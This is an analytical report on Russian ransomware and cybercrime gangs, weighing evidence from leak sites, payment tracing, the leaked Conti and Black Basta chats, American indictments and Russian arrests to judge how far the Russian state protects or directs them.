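Russian victims may be missing from leak sites for more than one reason. Ransomware groups normally use these sites to shame victims who have not paid. They have no reason to list a victim they have given a free decryption key and an apology, so a leak site may list no Russian companies even if affiliates occasionally hit one.

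### Genesis Market

Some criminals steal passwords instead of encrypting files. They use infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords and browser cookies from a victim's computer, and often sell the stolen data to other criminals. Genesis Market was a website for such sales. Each listing offered one victim's data, detailed enough for the buyer to imitate that person's browser and get into accounts that were still logged in.

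Nurmi and colleagues copied 480,994 of these listings between April 2019 and May 2022. They found victims in nearly every country, but none in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan or North Korea. Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and China had few victims for their number of internet users.

Chance cannot explain the lack of Russian listings. Russia has roughly 3 per cent of the world's internet users, so if thieves had picked victims at random, about 14,000 of the listings would have been Russian. North Korea's absence from the listings means much less, because hardly anyone there can use the internet.

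A low price for Russians' data seems unlikely to explain why they were missing. Nurmi and colleagues found that asking prices depended on how many accounts a listing gave access to, and that the victim's country made no difference. On average, sellers asked $6.26 plus five cents per account, and half the listings cost $5 or less. Romania and Bulgaria, which are not rich by European standards, had unusually many victims. The study covered asking prices, not completed sales, but the Lurk group and the eight men whom Russian police arrested in 2012 had also found Russian targets worth robbing.

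Nurmi and colleagues infer that Genesis Market operated from Russia. They add that its web address led to a Russian server before the FBI seized the address in 2023. Their inference is plausible but not certain, because criminals rent servers in countries where they do not live, and a market run from elsewhere might also have followed the wishes of Russian suppliers.

The filtering may well have happened at the market rather than in the malware. The researchers also collected 1.8 million infection records from 14 infostealer networks. Nearly every country had victims in those records too, and the researchers did not mention a gap for Russia. If those networks did infect Russians, somebody must have removed the Russian records before they went on sale.

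### Where the ransom money goes

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, follows payments to the addresses that each ransomware strain uses and then judges where the strain comes from. After the Geneva summit of June 2021, SC Media's *Ransomware that avoids Russian speakers gets 90% of payments* reported the company's finding that, since 2020, more than 90 per cent of the ransoms it could trace to major strains had gone to strains whose code spares the CIS.

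Chainalysis reported on 14 February 2022 that almost three-quarters of ransomware revenue in 2021 (74 per cent, according to SC Media), or some $400 million, went to addresses "highly likely" to have Russian affiliations (CoinDesk, 2022). Chainalysis used three criteria: whether a strain avoids former Soviet countries, whether it has other markers such as language and location, and whether it has ties to the Russian group Evil Corp.

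Avoiding former Soviet countries is one of the criteria behind the 74 per cent figure, so the figure cannot be evidence that Russian groups avoid those countries. It may also include a gang from elsewhere that copied the language check. The 90 per cent figure does not have these problems because it describes only the code, but it covers only major strains and does not show where the people behind them live.

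Both figures also attribute the whole ransom to the strain, although the affiliate usually takes most of it. Castaño and colleagues traced 19 addresses that LockBit's affiliates had given to victims. For 16 of them, 19 to 20 per cent of the money went to an address in LockBit's database, and the rest probably went to the affiliate. If every Russia-linked strain had divided its income this way, the operators would have received about 15 per cent of all ransomware revenue in 2021. The other 59 per cent would have gone to affiliates, who could have been in Russia, Ukraine, Canada or elsewhere.

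A newer estimate comes from TRM Labs, another tracing company, whose *Comrades in Crime* (2024) covers crypto crime by "Russian-speaking threat actors". According to JD Supra's *Privacy Tip #408*, TRM attributes at least 69 per cent of ransomware proceeds in 2023, or more than $500 million, to them. SC Media described them as "Russia-based" gangs, which is a different claim. Millions of people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Israel and Germany speak Russian, and police in some of those countries do arrest hackers. The two companies counted different things, so the difference between 74 and 69 per cent does not show a decline.

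The Russian share looks smaller in a count of victims. Nershi and Grossman attribute 45.5 per cent of the victims they count to Russia-based groups, but they group every gang of unknown origin with those based elsewhere. Together, the estimates suggest that most ransom money goes to strains with Russian-speaking operators. Nobody has measured how much of it ends up with people in Russia.

### The victims in Nershi and Grossman's data

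Nershi and Grossman compiled their list of 4,194 victims in 102 countries from leak sites, which they visited regularly between October 2021 and May 2022, and from a public dataset by the security company Dark Tracer. Only 421 victims appeared in both collections, so each collection probably missed many. Eight Russia-based groups attacked 1,910 of the victims, and 47 groups from elsewhere or of unknown origin attacked the other 2,284. Nershi and Grossman do not explain in the paper's main text how they decided that a group was based in Russia.

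The Russia-based groups had a larger share of their victims in the United States than the other groups did (58.9 per cent against 45.0 per cent), and also in Britain (6.4 against 3.8 per cent). They had a smaller share outside the six countries with the most victims (22.3 against 35.3 per cent). A government hostile to the West might want this pattern, but so might a gang that had learned to negotiate in English and preferred rich, insured victims.

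Russia-based groups and other groups differed little in the sectors they attacked. Schools and universities made up 5.0 per cent of the Russia-based groups' victims and 2.7 per cent of the others', while public administration made up 4.6 and 3.6 per cent. Financial and technology companies were less common among the Russia-based groups' victims. An intelligence service choosing the targets would probably not have chosen more schools and fewer technology companies.

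The data could also have been used to test the haven argument directly, by checking whether Russia-based groups list fewer victims in Russia and neighbouring countries than other groups do. The main text does not include this test, and the gangs of unknown origin would make its result less clear.

Leak sites are an imperfect source. Victims who pay quickly often never appear on them, and a listing may appear weeks after the break-in. Some listings are false. Recorded Future describes a group calling itself Babuk 2.0, which appeared in January 2025 and initially listed 64 victims. The security company GuidePoint found that 56 of them had already appeared on the sites of three other groups. This happened after the period Nershi and Grossman studied, but gangs had reasons to exaggerate during that period too.

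### Attacks before elections

Nershi and Grossman based their finding about elections on the six countries with the most victims (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy) from February 2020 to April 2022. They counted the attacks in each country on each day, which gave 4,914 observations. They then used a statistical model to estimate how many more attacks happened in the run-up to an election, after allowing for each country's usual level and for months when attacks were high everywhere.

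The estimate of 0.266 for Russia-based groups in the last month means about one extra attack per country every four days, because the model predicts the number of attacks. The paper instead describes it as a 26.6 per cent increase in the chance of an attack on a given day. The paper also includes a version of the model that predicts only whether there was at least one attack that day. In that version, the chance rises by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the length of the period.

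The other groups' estimates are also positive but less precise, so concluding that the two kinds of group behaved differently requires a test of the difference between them, which the paper does not include. The last column of the table gives a rough test, based on the paper's published figures and assuming that the two sets of estimates are independent. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure uncertainty. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

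| Outcome and period before the election | Russia-based groups | Other groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attacks per country per day, one month | 0.27 (0.10) | 0.21 (0.22) | 0.05 (0.24) |
| Same, two months | 0.41 (0.08) | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.18) |
| Same, three months | 0.42 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.12) | 0.24 (0.18) |
| Rise in the chance of any attack that day, one month | 6.9 points (3.3) | 4.5 points (3.9) | 2.4 points (5.1) |
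| Same, two months | 10.2 points (2.5) | 2.6 points (2.8) | 7.6 points (3.8) |
| Same, three months | 9.3 points (2.1) | 0.9 points (2.3) | 8.4 points (3.1) |

None of the differences in the number of attacks is significant. The differences over two and three months are significant in the yes-or-no version, which gives some support to the claim that Russia-based groups behaved differently. But the standard errors are probably too small. They treat each country as one cluster of related observations, a method that works well with several dozen clusters but tends to understate the uncertainty when there are only six. Britain, one of the six, had no national vote in the period, and Canada and Germany voted six days apart, so their elections hardly count as separate occasions.

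The United States may also account for much of the result. Over the three years of data, Russia-based groups listed about one American victim a day and about one Canadian victim every nine days. The model adjusts for busy months by adding the same number of attacks in all six countries. If the gangs were unusually active everywhere in the autumn of 2020, the United States would have had far more additional attacks than Canada, and the surplus could appear in the model as an effect of the presidential election. Conti, one of the largest Russia-based groups, first appeared in July 2020, about four months before that vote. SC Media quotes Nershi as saying that Russia-based attacks start to increase around four months before elections. The match with Conti's appearance may be a coincidence, but a new gang's growth could be mistaken for political timing.

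Nershi and Grossman offer three explanations for the increase. The gangs may have wanted to damage election systems, they may have wanted to cause chaos, or they may have reused break-in methods that some of their members had developed for government hacking before the election. To distinguish between these explanations, Nershi and Grossman divided the victims by sector. Attacks on government bodies rose slightly in the last two months before the vote. Attacks on communications, finance, energy and utilities, which they had chosen as likely targets for causing chaos, fell over the last three months. Most of the increase was in the other sectors, which they regard as tentative support for the third explanation.

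Attacks on ordinary companies would also increase if the gangs were simply doing more business. The data do not record how the attackers got in, so they cannot show that anyone reused a government tool. Some individual incidents are more suggestive. In 2019, attackers who had been inside the computers of several Louisiana parishes for months waited until six days before a state election to launch their ransomware. They may have hoped to disrupt the vote, or thought that officials in a hurry would pay.

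### The later version

Stanford FSI's *New Paper* is a later version of the study, still a working paper. It again finds more attacks by Russia-based groups one and two months before elections, and it adds two results about the invasion of Ukraine. Companies that left Russia or suspended business there were more likely to be hit by ransomware in the following months, possibly as retaliation. The daily number of attacks also fell after the invasion, which the authors think could mean that Russia had enlisted ransomware operators for its cyber offensive against Ukraine.

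The retaliation result is interesting because profit does not easily explain that choice of victims. But most companies with a business in Russia to close were large and well known, and ransomware groups favor such companies anyway. A fair test would compare them with equally large companies that stayed in Russia or had never been there. The fall in attacks has at least one other explanation. The war divided gangs that had both Russian and Ukrainian members, and after Conti's leaders declared their support for Russia, somebody leaked the group's internal files. The data stop at the end of April 2022, about two months after the invasion, so they cannot show how long the fall lasted.

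### Fear, loyalty and orders

There is good evidence that criminals in and around Russia avoid Russian victims, and it comes from sources with different weaknesses. Poverty does not explain the avoidance well, given the prices on Genesis Market. Loyalty to Russia may play some part, though it would be hard to distinguish from fear by looking at malware code. The administrator of LockBit seems to have been afraid, however. Loyalty might explain why he returned the files and apologised, but he also insisted that somebody else was responsible.

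Fear of arrest alone would produce this avoidance, so it is not evidence that the state directs the criminals. If the state did direct them, their choice of foreign targets should reflect it. For instance, gangs might pass over companies that pay large ransoms in favour of ones with valuable secrets. The sector figures show little sign of this, and the findings on elections are too uncertain to establish state direction on their own.

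Leak sites and payment records cannot rule out state direction either, because a gang that steals documents for an intelligence service has no reason to demand a ransom or publish the victim's name. The evidence that Conti's leaders discussed hacking the investigative group Bellingcat for the FSB came from their leaked chats.

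## What leaked chats and indictments show about protection and recruitment

Two large leaks let outsiders read what ransomware criminals in Russia told one another about the security services. One consists of chats from Conti and the closely connected Trickbot group. The other comes from Black Basta, a gang with several former Conti members. American officials have also accused particular hackers of working for the FSB. Together these sources describe four kinds of contact, or supposed contact, with the state:

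- tasking, in which an official asks for particular work and the criminal does it
- paid protection, in which the criminal gives officials money or something else of value and they leave him alone
- a voluntary favour, which the criminal offers without anyone asking
- a boast, in which the criminal or one of his subordinates claims a connection that no independent evidence supports

The categories overlap. A gang leader who volunteers stolen files may be hoping for protection, and he can't easily refuse a request from an officer who could arrest him.

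### The Conti and Trickbot chats

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti announced its full support for the Russian government. Two days later, a Twitter account called @ContiLeaks began publishing the gang's internal files. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) counts 168,624 messages from one chat server and 88,110 from another, covering June 2020 to February 2022. It attributes the leak to a Ukrainian security researcher, while The Record's *Black Basta is latest ransomware group to be hit by leak* names a Ukrainian affiliate as the source. They may both be right, because according to Nershi and Grossman, a Ukrainian member passed the files to a researcher, who put them online.

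Either person had a reason to embarrass Russia, but the chats are almost certainly genuine. Gray and colleagues found that bitcoin addresses in the messages had received money from known Conti ransom payments. They also cite other researchers who matched gaps in the logs to times when police disrupted the gang. Krebs on Security reports that Conti's leaders noticed trouble within hours when America's National Security Agency took over Trickbot's network of hijacked computers in September 2020. A forger could have read about that operation in the press, but would have struggled to include hundreds of addresses that matched real payments. These checks don't establish whether what the gang's members wrote was true.

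A separate release, known as TrickLeaks, contained chats and personal details of Trickbot members. Nisos, a security company, examined the messages from June 2020 to November 2021 and found no direct link to the Russian government, but concluded that several members probably believed the FSB or the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, supported them. These members may have known of such support, or they may have been repeating what other cybercriminals said. *The Kremlin is providing a safe harbor for ransomware* (Bajak, 2021) quotes an experienced user of a Russian-language criminal forum who told others, "Love your country and nothing will happen to you."

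### The Bellingcat files

The best-known exchange took place on 9 April 2021 and concerned Bellingcat, which had investigated the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The Intercept (2022) published a translation. A Conti manager known as Mango asked a senior member, Professor, whether they were really interested in "such data" and whether they were patriots. Professor replied that of course they were. Eighteen minutes later Mango pasted messages from a third person, johnyboy77, who had working passwords for someone at Bellingcat and was downloading files. His messages included the words "NAVALNI FSB".

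The Intercept thinks the exchange seems to show Conti acting on an FSB order. But the words could equally be a folder name, since FSB agents were the suspects in the poisoning and a journalist might well have given that label to files on the case. The published messages contain no request from the FSB, and johnyboy77 seems to have offered the material before Mango asked him for details. But Mango mentioned that somebody might decipher the files "there", which suggests he had an outside recipient in mind.

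Christo Grozev, then Bellingcat's executive director, supplied the main evidence that the FSB ordered the hack. He said Bellingcat received an anonymous tip in 2021 that a cybercrime group had hacked a contributor on the FSB's behalf and wanted only material on Navalny. If he remembered correctly, the tip is independent of the leaked chats, but he made it public only after they appeared.

Other writers are more confident. Nershi and Grossman, relying on press and industry accounts, write that the FSB requested the hack and that Conti later handed over stolen documents. They add that the leaders discussed a payment from an unnamed partner, which they think may have been part of the government. The security company Rapid7 (2022) inferred from the April exchange that the FSB was involved in some of Conti's funding, although the messages in The Intercept do not mention money. Rapid7's post, written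 within days of the leak, also said Conti's main bitcoin address contained more than $2 billion. Gray and colleagues later traced about $104 million in income to Conti and its predecessor, Ryuk.

The published messages suggest that the criminals acted voluntarily, as a favour to the state. The tip Grozev received makes it a real possibility that the state assigned them the task, but nobody outside Bellingcat can check who gave him the tip or where that person got the information.

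### Academi, the GRU list and COVID-19

The chats about Academi, an American private military company formerly called Blackwater, are better evidence of tasking. Conti broke into its network in July 2020, according to Recorded Future. *Conti Leaks*, by Trellix, another security company, describes how Conti's boss, Stern, told his subordinates to look mainly for chats, contracts, personal information, emails and accounts. The request seems to have come from one of two "offices". Trellix thinks one was probably the FSB's St Petersburg headquarters, because a manager called Target mentioned its address to Professor.

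Members called such jobs "pioneering", after the Soviet youth organisation, which Trellix takes to mean volunteer work. That would make them unpaid work done on request, somewhere between an assignment and a favour. The attack also had a commercial side. Maze, another ransomware gang that apparently took part, was negotiating with one of the victims, and criminals seeking a ransom have their own uses for contracts and accounts. Recorded Future thinks the Russian government received files from Academi but can't tell whether it had asked for them. No message from an official has appeared, so the only available account of the request is Stern's.

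Recorded Future also reports that Professor gave the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, a list to review. Some researchers guess that it contained past victims whom the GRU might want to attack again. Recorded Future adds that Professor knew his "paying" contacts in the SVR wanted intelligence about COVID-19. It is not clear whether the SVR was paying him as an informant or he was paying the SVR for protection.

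The COVID-19 request counts as tasking if Professor was telling the truth, but there is no sign that he supplied anything. The GRU list could be a favour or a response to a request. Recorded Future itself calls the evidence of tasking anecdotal.

### Protection for Stern

The clearest evidence of protection in the Conti chats is a warning to Stern. Nershi and Grossman recount that a government insider told him Russian police had reopened a case against the group at America's request. The insider assured him that there would be no serious investigation but advised him to lie low for at least ten days. This is more convincing than general talk about friends in the FSB because it concerns a particular case and includes practical advice.

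It is unknown whether Stern paid for the warning. Gray and colleagues traced about $31 million in expenses, which they classified as salaries and reimbursements. Stern could have hidden a bribe among these or paid it in cash. The warning is therefore evidence of protection, but not necessarily of paid protection.

Stern's employees thought he was very well connected. Angelo, a programmer, told a colleague that Stern was close to the FSB or a similar body, according to Trellix. In another conversation, members said their boss's power had saved them from being arrested by the FSB, as some members of REvil had been. Such talk may have been partly in jest. Target also told a colleague called Troy that he would get a reward in the Kremlin if they really had encrypted an American bank.

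In 2025 Germany's federal criminal police identified Stern as Vitalii Kovalev, a 36-year-old Russian, and accused him of founding Trickbot, BleepingComputer reported. American authorities had already charged and sanctioned Kovalev in 2023, when they considered him a senior member, according to SecurityWeek. No court has tested the German identification.

Recorded Future also cites a claim from the Black Basta chats as evidence against Kovalev, but the claim may be about someone else. Chuck, a developer of the Qakbot malware, claimed that "Bentley" had links to the FSB. Recorded Future takes Bentley to be Kovalev, but it also lists Bentley as an alias of Maksim Galochkin, another Trickbot suspect. Nisos treats Bentley, Manuel, Max17 and volhvb as one person, and Recorded Future lists all four names among Galochkin's aliases. Trellix also describes Stern giving Bentley instructions in the Conti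 chats, so Stern and Bentley were probably different people.

Chuck may therefore have meant Galochkin. Without Chuck's remark, the published case that Kovalev worked with the FSB rests mainly on the German identification and what Kovalev's alleged subordinates said about Stern. Their talk is no better than a boast as evidence about the FSB. The warning about the police case shows that Stern had a useful friend in government, but not which agency the friend worked for.

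### The Black Basta chats

On 11 February 2025 a Telegram user called ExploitWhispers published Black Basta's internal chats. They run from 18 September 2023 to 28 September 2024, according to Communications of the ACM. Intel 471, a company that monitors cybercriminals, counted 197,000 messages from 80 chat rooms. The leaker accused the gang of attacking Russian banks, but Intel 471 could not verify this. Trellix suggests the leaker might be an unhappy affiliate, a security researcher or a competitor.

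Computer Weekly's *Ransomware* explains how its French sister site and other researchers authenticated the file. They compared victims mentioned in the chats with known victims and traced bitcoin payments that connected the gang's leader, GG, to Tramp, an alias of a former Conti associate. The leaker identified GG as a Russian named Oleg Nefedov.

Armenian police arrested a man of that name in Yerevan on 21 June 2024. GG then stopped posting until early July, which makes the identification more plausible. When he returned, he told Chuck he had been arrested and had escaped with the help of "friends at a really high level". Chuck asked whether he had paid a lot. GG also claimed to have contacted senior officials to arrange a "green corridor" out of the country, according to The Hacker News (2025).

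Armenian press reports, which Intel 471 summarises, give a less dramatic explanation. The court had 72 hours to decide whether to keep Nefedov in custody, and the judge scheduled the hearing too late. The deadline passed at 4 p.m. on 24 June, Nefedov's lawyer asked for a 15-minute adjournment, and Nefedov walked out. The judge later faced disciplinary action. Somebody may have bribed or pressured him, or he may have made a mistake that GG's friends then took credit for.

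The arrest and release almost certainly happened, but GG's claim that Russian officials played a role is an unverified boast. GG said that his friend ran "big corporations" and that another, more senior person knew about his situation. Intel 471 could not identify either of them. If GG was telling the truth, he had paid for or inherited the protection of a powerful person, who did not necessarily work for an intelligence service.

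Tramp made his most explicit claim about the services in a separate set of private chats with an associate, which an anonymous person gave to journalists in December 2024. On 12 November 2022 he wrote that he regularly "supplied" the FSB and GRU and worked a desk job with fixed hours, according to Computer Weekly. He could have meant supplying money, stolen data or both. The desk job might suggest government employment, though Conti also had offices, salaries and regular working hours. This claim too is a boast, but finding the payments would show that he paid for protection.

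### The American cases

The strongest allegation that the Russian state directed hackers concerns the 2014 theft of data from more than 500 million Yahoo accounts, which did not involve ransomware. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two FSB officers and two hackers over the theft. Some of the accounts belonged to journalists and to American and Russian officials. Bajak notes that one of the officers, Dmitry Dokuchaev, worked in the FSB office that cooperated with the FBI on computer crime.

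The first hacker, Alexsey Belan, had already been indicted in the United States. He had escaped to Russia after his arrest in another European country in 2013. Prosecutors allege that, instead of arresting him as the United States and Interpol had asked, the officers recruited him for the Yahoo operation. According to Nershi and Grossman's summary of the indictment, the FSB also passed him information about the American case against him and let him use the hack to make money.

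According to the charges, the FSB paid the other hacker, Karim Baratov, who lived in Canada. He pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017 and later received a five-year prison sentence. His plea makes the Yahoo case better established than the others, although the two officers and Belan have never stood trial in the United States.

Evil Corp is closer to the ransomware business. In December 2019 American authorities charged and sanctioned its leader, Maksim Yakubets. According to Bajak, they alleged that he had worked for the FSB since 2017 and that his tasks included stealing confidential documents. The Treasury Department added that he was applying for an FSB licence to handle classified information. This claim is unusually specific, which suggests that American officials had seen Russian documents or communications. They did not publish any, and the government can impose sanctions without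 proving its claims in court.

Yakubets also had a family connection to the FSB through his father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former officer. When the United States and Britain sanctioned Benderskiy in October 2024, the US Treasury alleged that he had introduced Evil Corp to intelligence officials and used his influence to protect the group after the 2019 charges. On the American account, the case involves both tasking and protection. The protection seems to have come through a relative, so there is no need to assume that Yakubets paid for it.

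American prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev in 2014 with running GameOver Zeus, which criminals used to steal from bank accounts, and the Treasury sanctioned him in 2016 for theft for private gain. Neither accusation depends on work for Russian intelligence. The claim that he did such work comes from researchers who found that somebody had used the GameOver Zeus network to search Ukrainian computers for sensitive data. Intel 471 includes those searches among its examples of cooperation with the state.

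An ordinary bank thief has little reason to search for such material, so the searches are good evidence that somebody was spying. It is plausible that an officer instructed Bogachev, but the searches alone don't show whether that happened or whether he or an associate offered access.

### Denials and limits

Russian officials reject the accusations or refuse to discuss them. After the Yahoo charges, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied that any Russian agency, including the FSB, had any official involvement in illegal activity online. Denying "official" involvement does not rule out officers acting on their own. Bajak reports that in 2021 a spokesman for the Russian embassy in Washington told the Associated Press, "We do not comment on any indictments or rumors".

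The chats are also imperfect evidence. A gang leader who says he has friends in the FSB can reassure nervous employees and frighten partners who might cheat him, whether or not the friends exist. Translation adds some uncertainty, especially when writers use slang and leave out who did what. The Intercept notes that only some of Conti's chat rooms seem to have leaked.

The two leaks are not fully independent because they mostly describe one circle of Russian-speaking criminals. Tramp claimed to know 90 per cent of Conti, and Black Basta's negotiator, Tinker, had allegedly negotiated for Conti too. The leaders of this circle may have been unusually well connected, and smaller gangs may never have spoken to an intelligence officer.

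### Loose ties or active management?

Nershi and Grossman describe loose ties in which the gangs trade favours for safety but take no direct orders from the state. Recorded Future argues that since 2023 the government has moved from passively tolerating cybercriminals to actively managing them, protecting those who are useful to the state and sacrificing those who are not.

The two positions are closer than these phrases suggest and differ mainly over how much control the state has. Recorded Future also describes a pragmatic bargain without a single chain of command, and thinks criminals most likely pay for protection and help the services when asked. If the state actively manages the criminals, we would expect officials to make regular requests, influence the choice of victims and punish leaders who refuse. If the exchange is loose, we would expect contacts to be occasional and to depend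 on personal connections.

The Conti chats fit a loose exchange better. Researchers have identified only a handful of possible jobs for the security services in more than 250,000 messages over 20 months. The summary of Recorded Future's report refers to "direct, tasking-level coordination", a strong phrase for evidence that the company's own analysts call anecdotal. The Conti chats also ended in February 2022, so they cannot show a change that began in 2023. The Black Basta chats cover the later period, but GG's story in them is about a rescue by a powerful friend.

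Conti's leaders also behaved as if they felt unsafe. On 21 February 2022 employees learned that the boss had gone into hiding because of outside attention, according to The Intercept. The gang could not pay everyone and asked them to take two or three months off. Trellix describes members panicking when they found a Russian company on their list of victims. Some thought the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic but the police were on the Americans' side, according to Recorded Future. A government can still protect a gang that its agencies disagree about, but it is not managing that gang very closely.

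The Russian services could still have actively managed Conti without leaving much trace in the chats. Stern had no reason to tell hundreds of employees about his dealings with the FSB, and he may have met officials in person. Recorded Future relies heavily on the pattern of Russian arrests since 2024, which could support its view even if the chats do not. Punishment for refusing a request would be a clearer sign of control. Recorded Future believes that the services harass criminals who provide too little support, but in its account of Conti it names nobody who was punished for refusing a request.

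## What arrests, sentences, extraditions and prisoner swaps show

If Russian officials manage cybercriminals as actively as Recorded Future thinks, their choice of whom to arrest should reflect it. Selective enforcement means prosecuting some offenders and sparing others based on their political value rather than their offence. Comparing people who did similar jobs, and those who stayed in Russia with those who left, helps distinguish it from ordinary police work.

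| Role | What Russian authorities did | What other authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Money services | Detained nearly 100 people over Cryptex and UAPS in October 2024 | Seized servers and cryptocurrency in September 2024 |
| Hosting companies | Arrested the head of Aeza in April 2025; no known action against Media Land | Sanctioned both companies; charged three people over Media Land in July 2026 |
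| Developers and other staff | Arrested Angelo of Trickbot and detained Bio of Conti in 2024 | Arrested an alleged Qilin developer in Japan in May 2026 and sent him to Germany |
| Attackers and sellers of access | Arrested the ransomware hacker Wazawaka in November 2024 | Sentenced Aleksei Volkov to 81 months; extradited Roman Khlynovskiy for trial |
| Suspects on Europe's most-wanted list in 2025 | No known action | Named them publicly |

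### The Cryptex raids

Ransomware groups and card thieves need someone to turn their takings into spendable money. Sergey Ivanov ran three services that allegedly did this: the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex, the payment system UAPS, and PM2BTC. The US government says they laundered more than a billion dollars. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized the services' servers and cryptocurrency as part of Operation Endgame, a police campaign, and the US Treasury sanctioned Ivanov and Cryptex.

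About a week later, on 2 October, Russia's Investigative Committee, which investigates serious crimes, announced its own case against Cryptex and UAPS. It said it had detained nearly 100 people and seized roubles worth $16 million, as well as vehicles and property. In December Ivanov was still in pre-trial detention and at least two other suspects were under house arrest.

Recorded Future doubts that anyone could prepare raids on that scale, in several regions, within a week. It concludes that the authorities had been watching the services for some time and acted when Western pressure made it harder to do nothing. The claim that they were already watching is convincing, and it is some of the best evidence that Russia can shut down a large criminal business when it wants to. The claim that Western pressure made them act is less certain, because investigators already preparing a case would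 also have had to hurry once the Western seizures warned their suspects.

### Who is expendable?

Recorded Future infers from the Cryptex case that Moscow can give up money services when foreign governments complain, because they bring the state little intelligence. Conti's members, by contrast, were worth keeping because they passed information to the security services.

The best support for this is the treatment of the people at the top. In May 2025 German police announced that four alleged Trickbot members were on Europe's most-wanted list. They included Vitalii Kovalev, whom police identify as Stern, and Mikhail Tsarev, known as Mango, an alias also used by the manager who had discussed the Bellingcat files. By the end of September Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of the four.

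Lower-ranking members were less safe from arrest. Fyodor Andreev, the programmer known as Angelo, was under arrest by mid-July 2024, about two months after German police put him on their wanted list. Russian authorities detained Bio that September for an unknown period. Recorded Future regards such detentions as a way to satisfy foreign critics, or to keep a hold over the gang, without breaking it up.

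But the division between money and intelligence does not fit every case. Wazawaka made his name in ransomware, not money laundering, and Russian police arrested him anyway. Evidently, a money service can also be useful to the state without supplying intelligence. Russia used Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange with an office in Moscow's business district, to evade sanctions, according to The Insider's *Троих экс-сотрудников полиции приговорили к 12–14 годам по делу о хищении активов*.

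Outsiders have some evidence that Conti's leaders helped the intelligence services, but almost none about whether Ivanov or Wazawaka did. It would be circular to infer from the two men's arrests that they were useless to the services, and then to explain the arrests by that uselessness.

#### Corruption

Criminals may be buying protection from individual officers. In January 2025 the Russian government seized $10 million in bitcoin from a former member of the Investigative Committee, the agency that had raided Cryptex. The seizure was part of a bribery case connected to the leaders of the criminal forum Infraud.

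The Garantex case shows how police could abuse their powers over cryptocurrency. In August 2026 a Moscow court sentenced three former officers, one of them from the interior ministry's cybercrime department, to between 12 and 14 years for taking a bribe and exceeding their authority. According to investigators, one officer sent Garantex an official request about two clients' wallets. Another opened a criminal case on a false complaint that the clients had stolen the money. The officers forged a judge's order to freeze the accounts, then lifted the freeze and had the money transferred to the supposed victim, who withdrew 6.2 million roubles in cash. They were caught after trying the same scheme on a client from St Petersburg, who complained.

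If bribery explains most protection, a criminal's safety depends on whether he has paid and whether his protector is still in office. Cryptex may have lost its protector. In September 2026 the Russian technology site CNews reported that Dmitry Dokuchaev, the former FSB officer charged in the Yahoo case, had complained about the confiscation of property in the Cryptex and UAPS case. He had already served a Russian prison sentence for treason. The confiscation makes it more likely that Cryptex was connected to the security services, but it does not prove that Dokuchaev protected Cryptex or UAPS.

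Recorded Future also repeats an unnamed researcher's claim that a member of the Russian parliament flew to Dubai on private planes with members of Conti. If so, a politician's friendship may protect Conti as much as the gang's value as a source of intelligence does.

#### Rival agencies and quiet arrests

Rivalry between agencies could produce the same pattern without any decision in the Kremlin. The Investigative Committee led the Cryptex case, while Conti's reported contacts were mostly in the intelligence services. An investigator who wants a big case but cannot pursue an FSB informant will look for suspects the FSB does not mind losing. Recorded Future concedes that the choice of Cryptex could reflect which agency investigated, and that its account leaves out both bribery and rivalry.

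Some arrests never become public. Recorded Future learned of several contacts between the police and Conti members from the leaked Black Basta chats, which end in September 2024. Similar detentions since then could have gone unnoticed. But a short detention is much easier to hide than a trial and a long sentence, so secrecy is a poor explanation for why all four men on the most-wanted list appear to be free.

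Publicly known sentences have often been light when the victims were foreign. Russian courts gave suspended sentences to suspects in the theft from RBS WorldPay, a payment company, and in 2025 they released four members of REvil for time already served. The police officers in the Garantex case received 12 to 14 years, which shows that Russian judges can impose long sentences in a case about stolen cryptocurrency. Those sentences are not directly comparable, though, since courts in many countries punish corrupt police severely.

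There is good evidence that Russia enforces its laws against cybercriminals selectively, but much weaker evidence that officials choose whom to prosecute based on suspects' value to intelligence agencies. The difference matters to foreign governments because pressure on the Kremlin may not influence officers who sell protection for their own profit.

### Two hosting companies

Bulletproof hosting companies rent out servers and ignore complaints and police requests about how customers use them. Recorded Future expected Russia to sacrifice such companies as it had sacrificed Cryptex, and cites the April 2025 arrest of Aeza's chief executive as an example.

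Aeza stayed in business after his arrest. In October 2026 researchers reported finding its infrastructure under new names, according to SecurityLab.ru's *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (2026). Its network had grown from 6,400 internet addresses to 137,000 in four years, though these figures do not show whether the arrest slowed the growth. Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected* attributes the network's survival to the supply chain behind it.

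Lyngaas reported in *US indicts Russians alleged to be at center of major cybercrime network* that American prosecutors announced charges in July 2026 against Aleksandr Volosovik, Kirill Zatolokin and Yulia Pankova in a case involving the company Media Land. The prosecutors say Media Land helped hackers attack American hospitals, schools and banks, causing $62 million in damage. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information about the company and its executives.

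Media Land itself was easy to find. It has been in Russia's business register since 2015, and prosecutors say its operators worked from a corporate office in St Petersburg. When the US Treasury sanctioned the three in 2025, it published a photograph of Zatolokin holding a weapon and wearing a Media Land T-shirt. Brett Leatherman of the FBI's cyber division told Lyngaas that the three were probably still shielding criminals after the indictment.

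The charges are unproven, but Russian police could at least have visited the office, so it is hard to attribute the lack of any known action to incapacity. It is also hard to explain why Aeza's chief executive went to jail while Media Land's managers apparently did not. Both companies sold infrastructure, and there is no public evidence that Media Land was more valuable to Russian intelligence.

### Caught on holiday

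Foreign police have had more success with suspects who travel. On 26 May 2026 Japanese police detained a 28-year-old Russian, Vladimir K., at a hotel in Osaka, where he was on holiday. German investigators believe he was a developer for Qilin, one of the most active ransomware groups, and used the name "snake".

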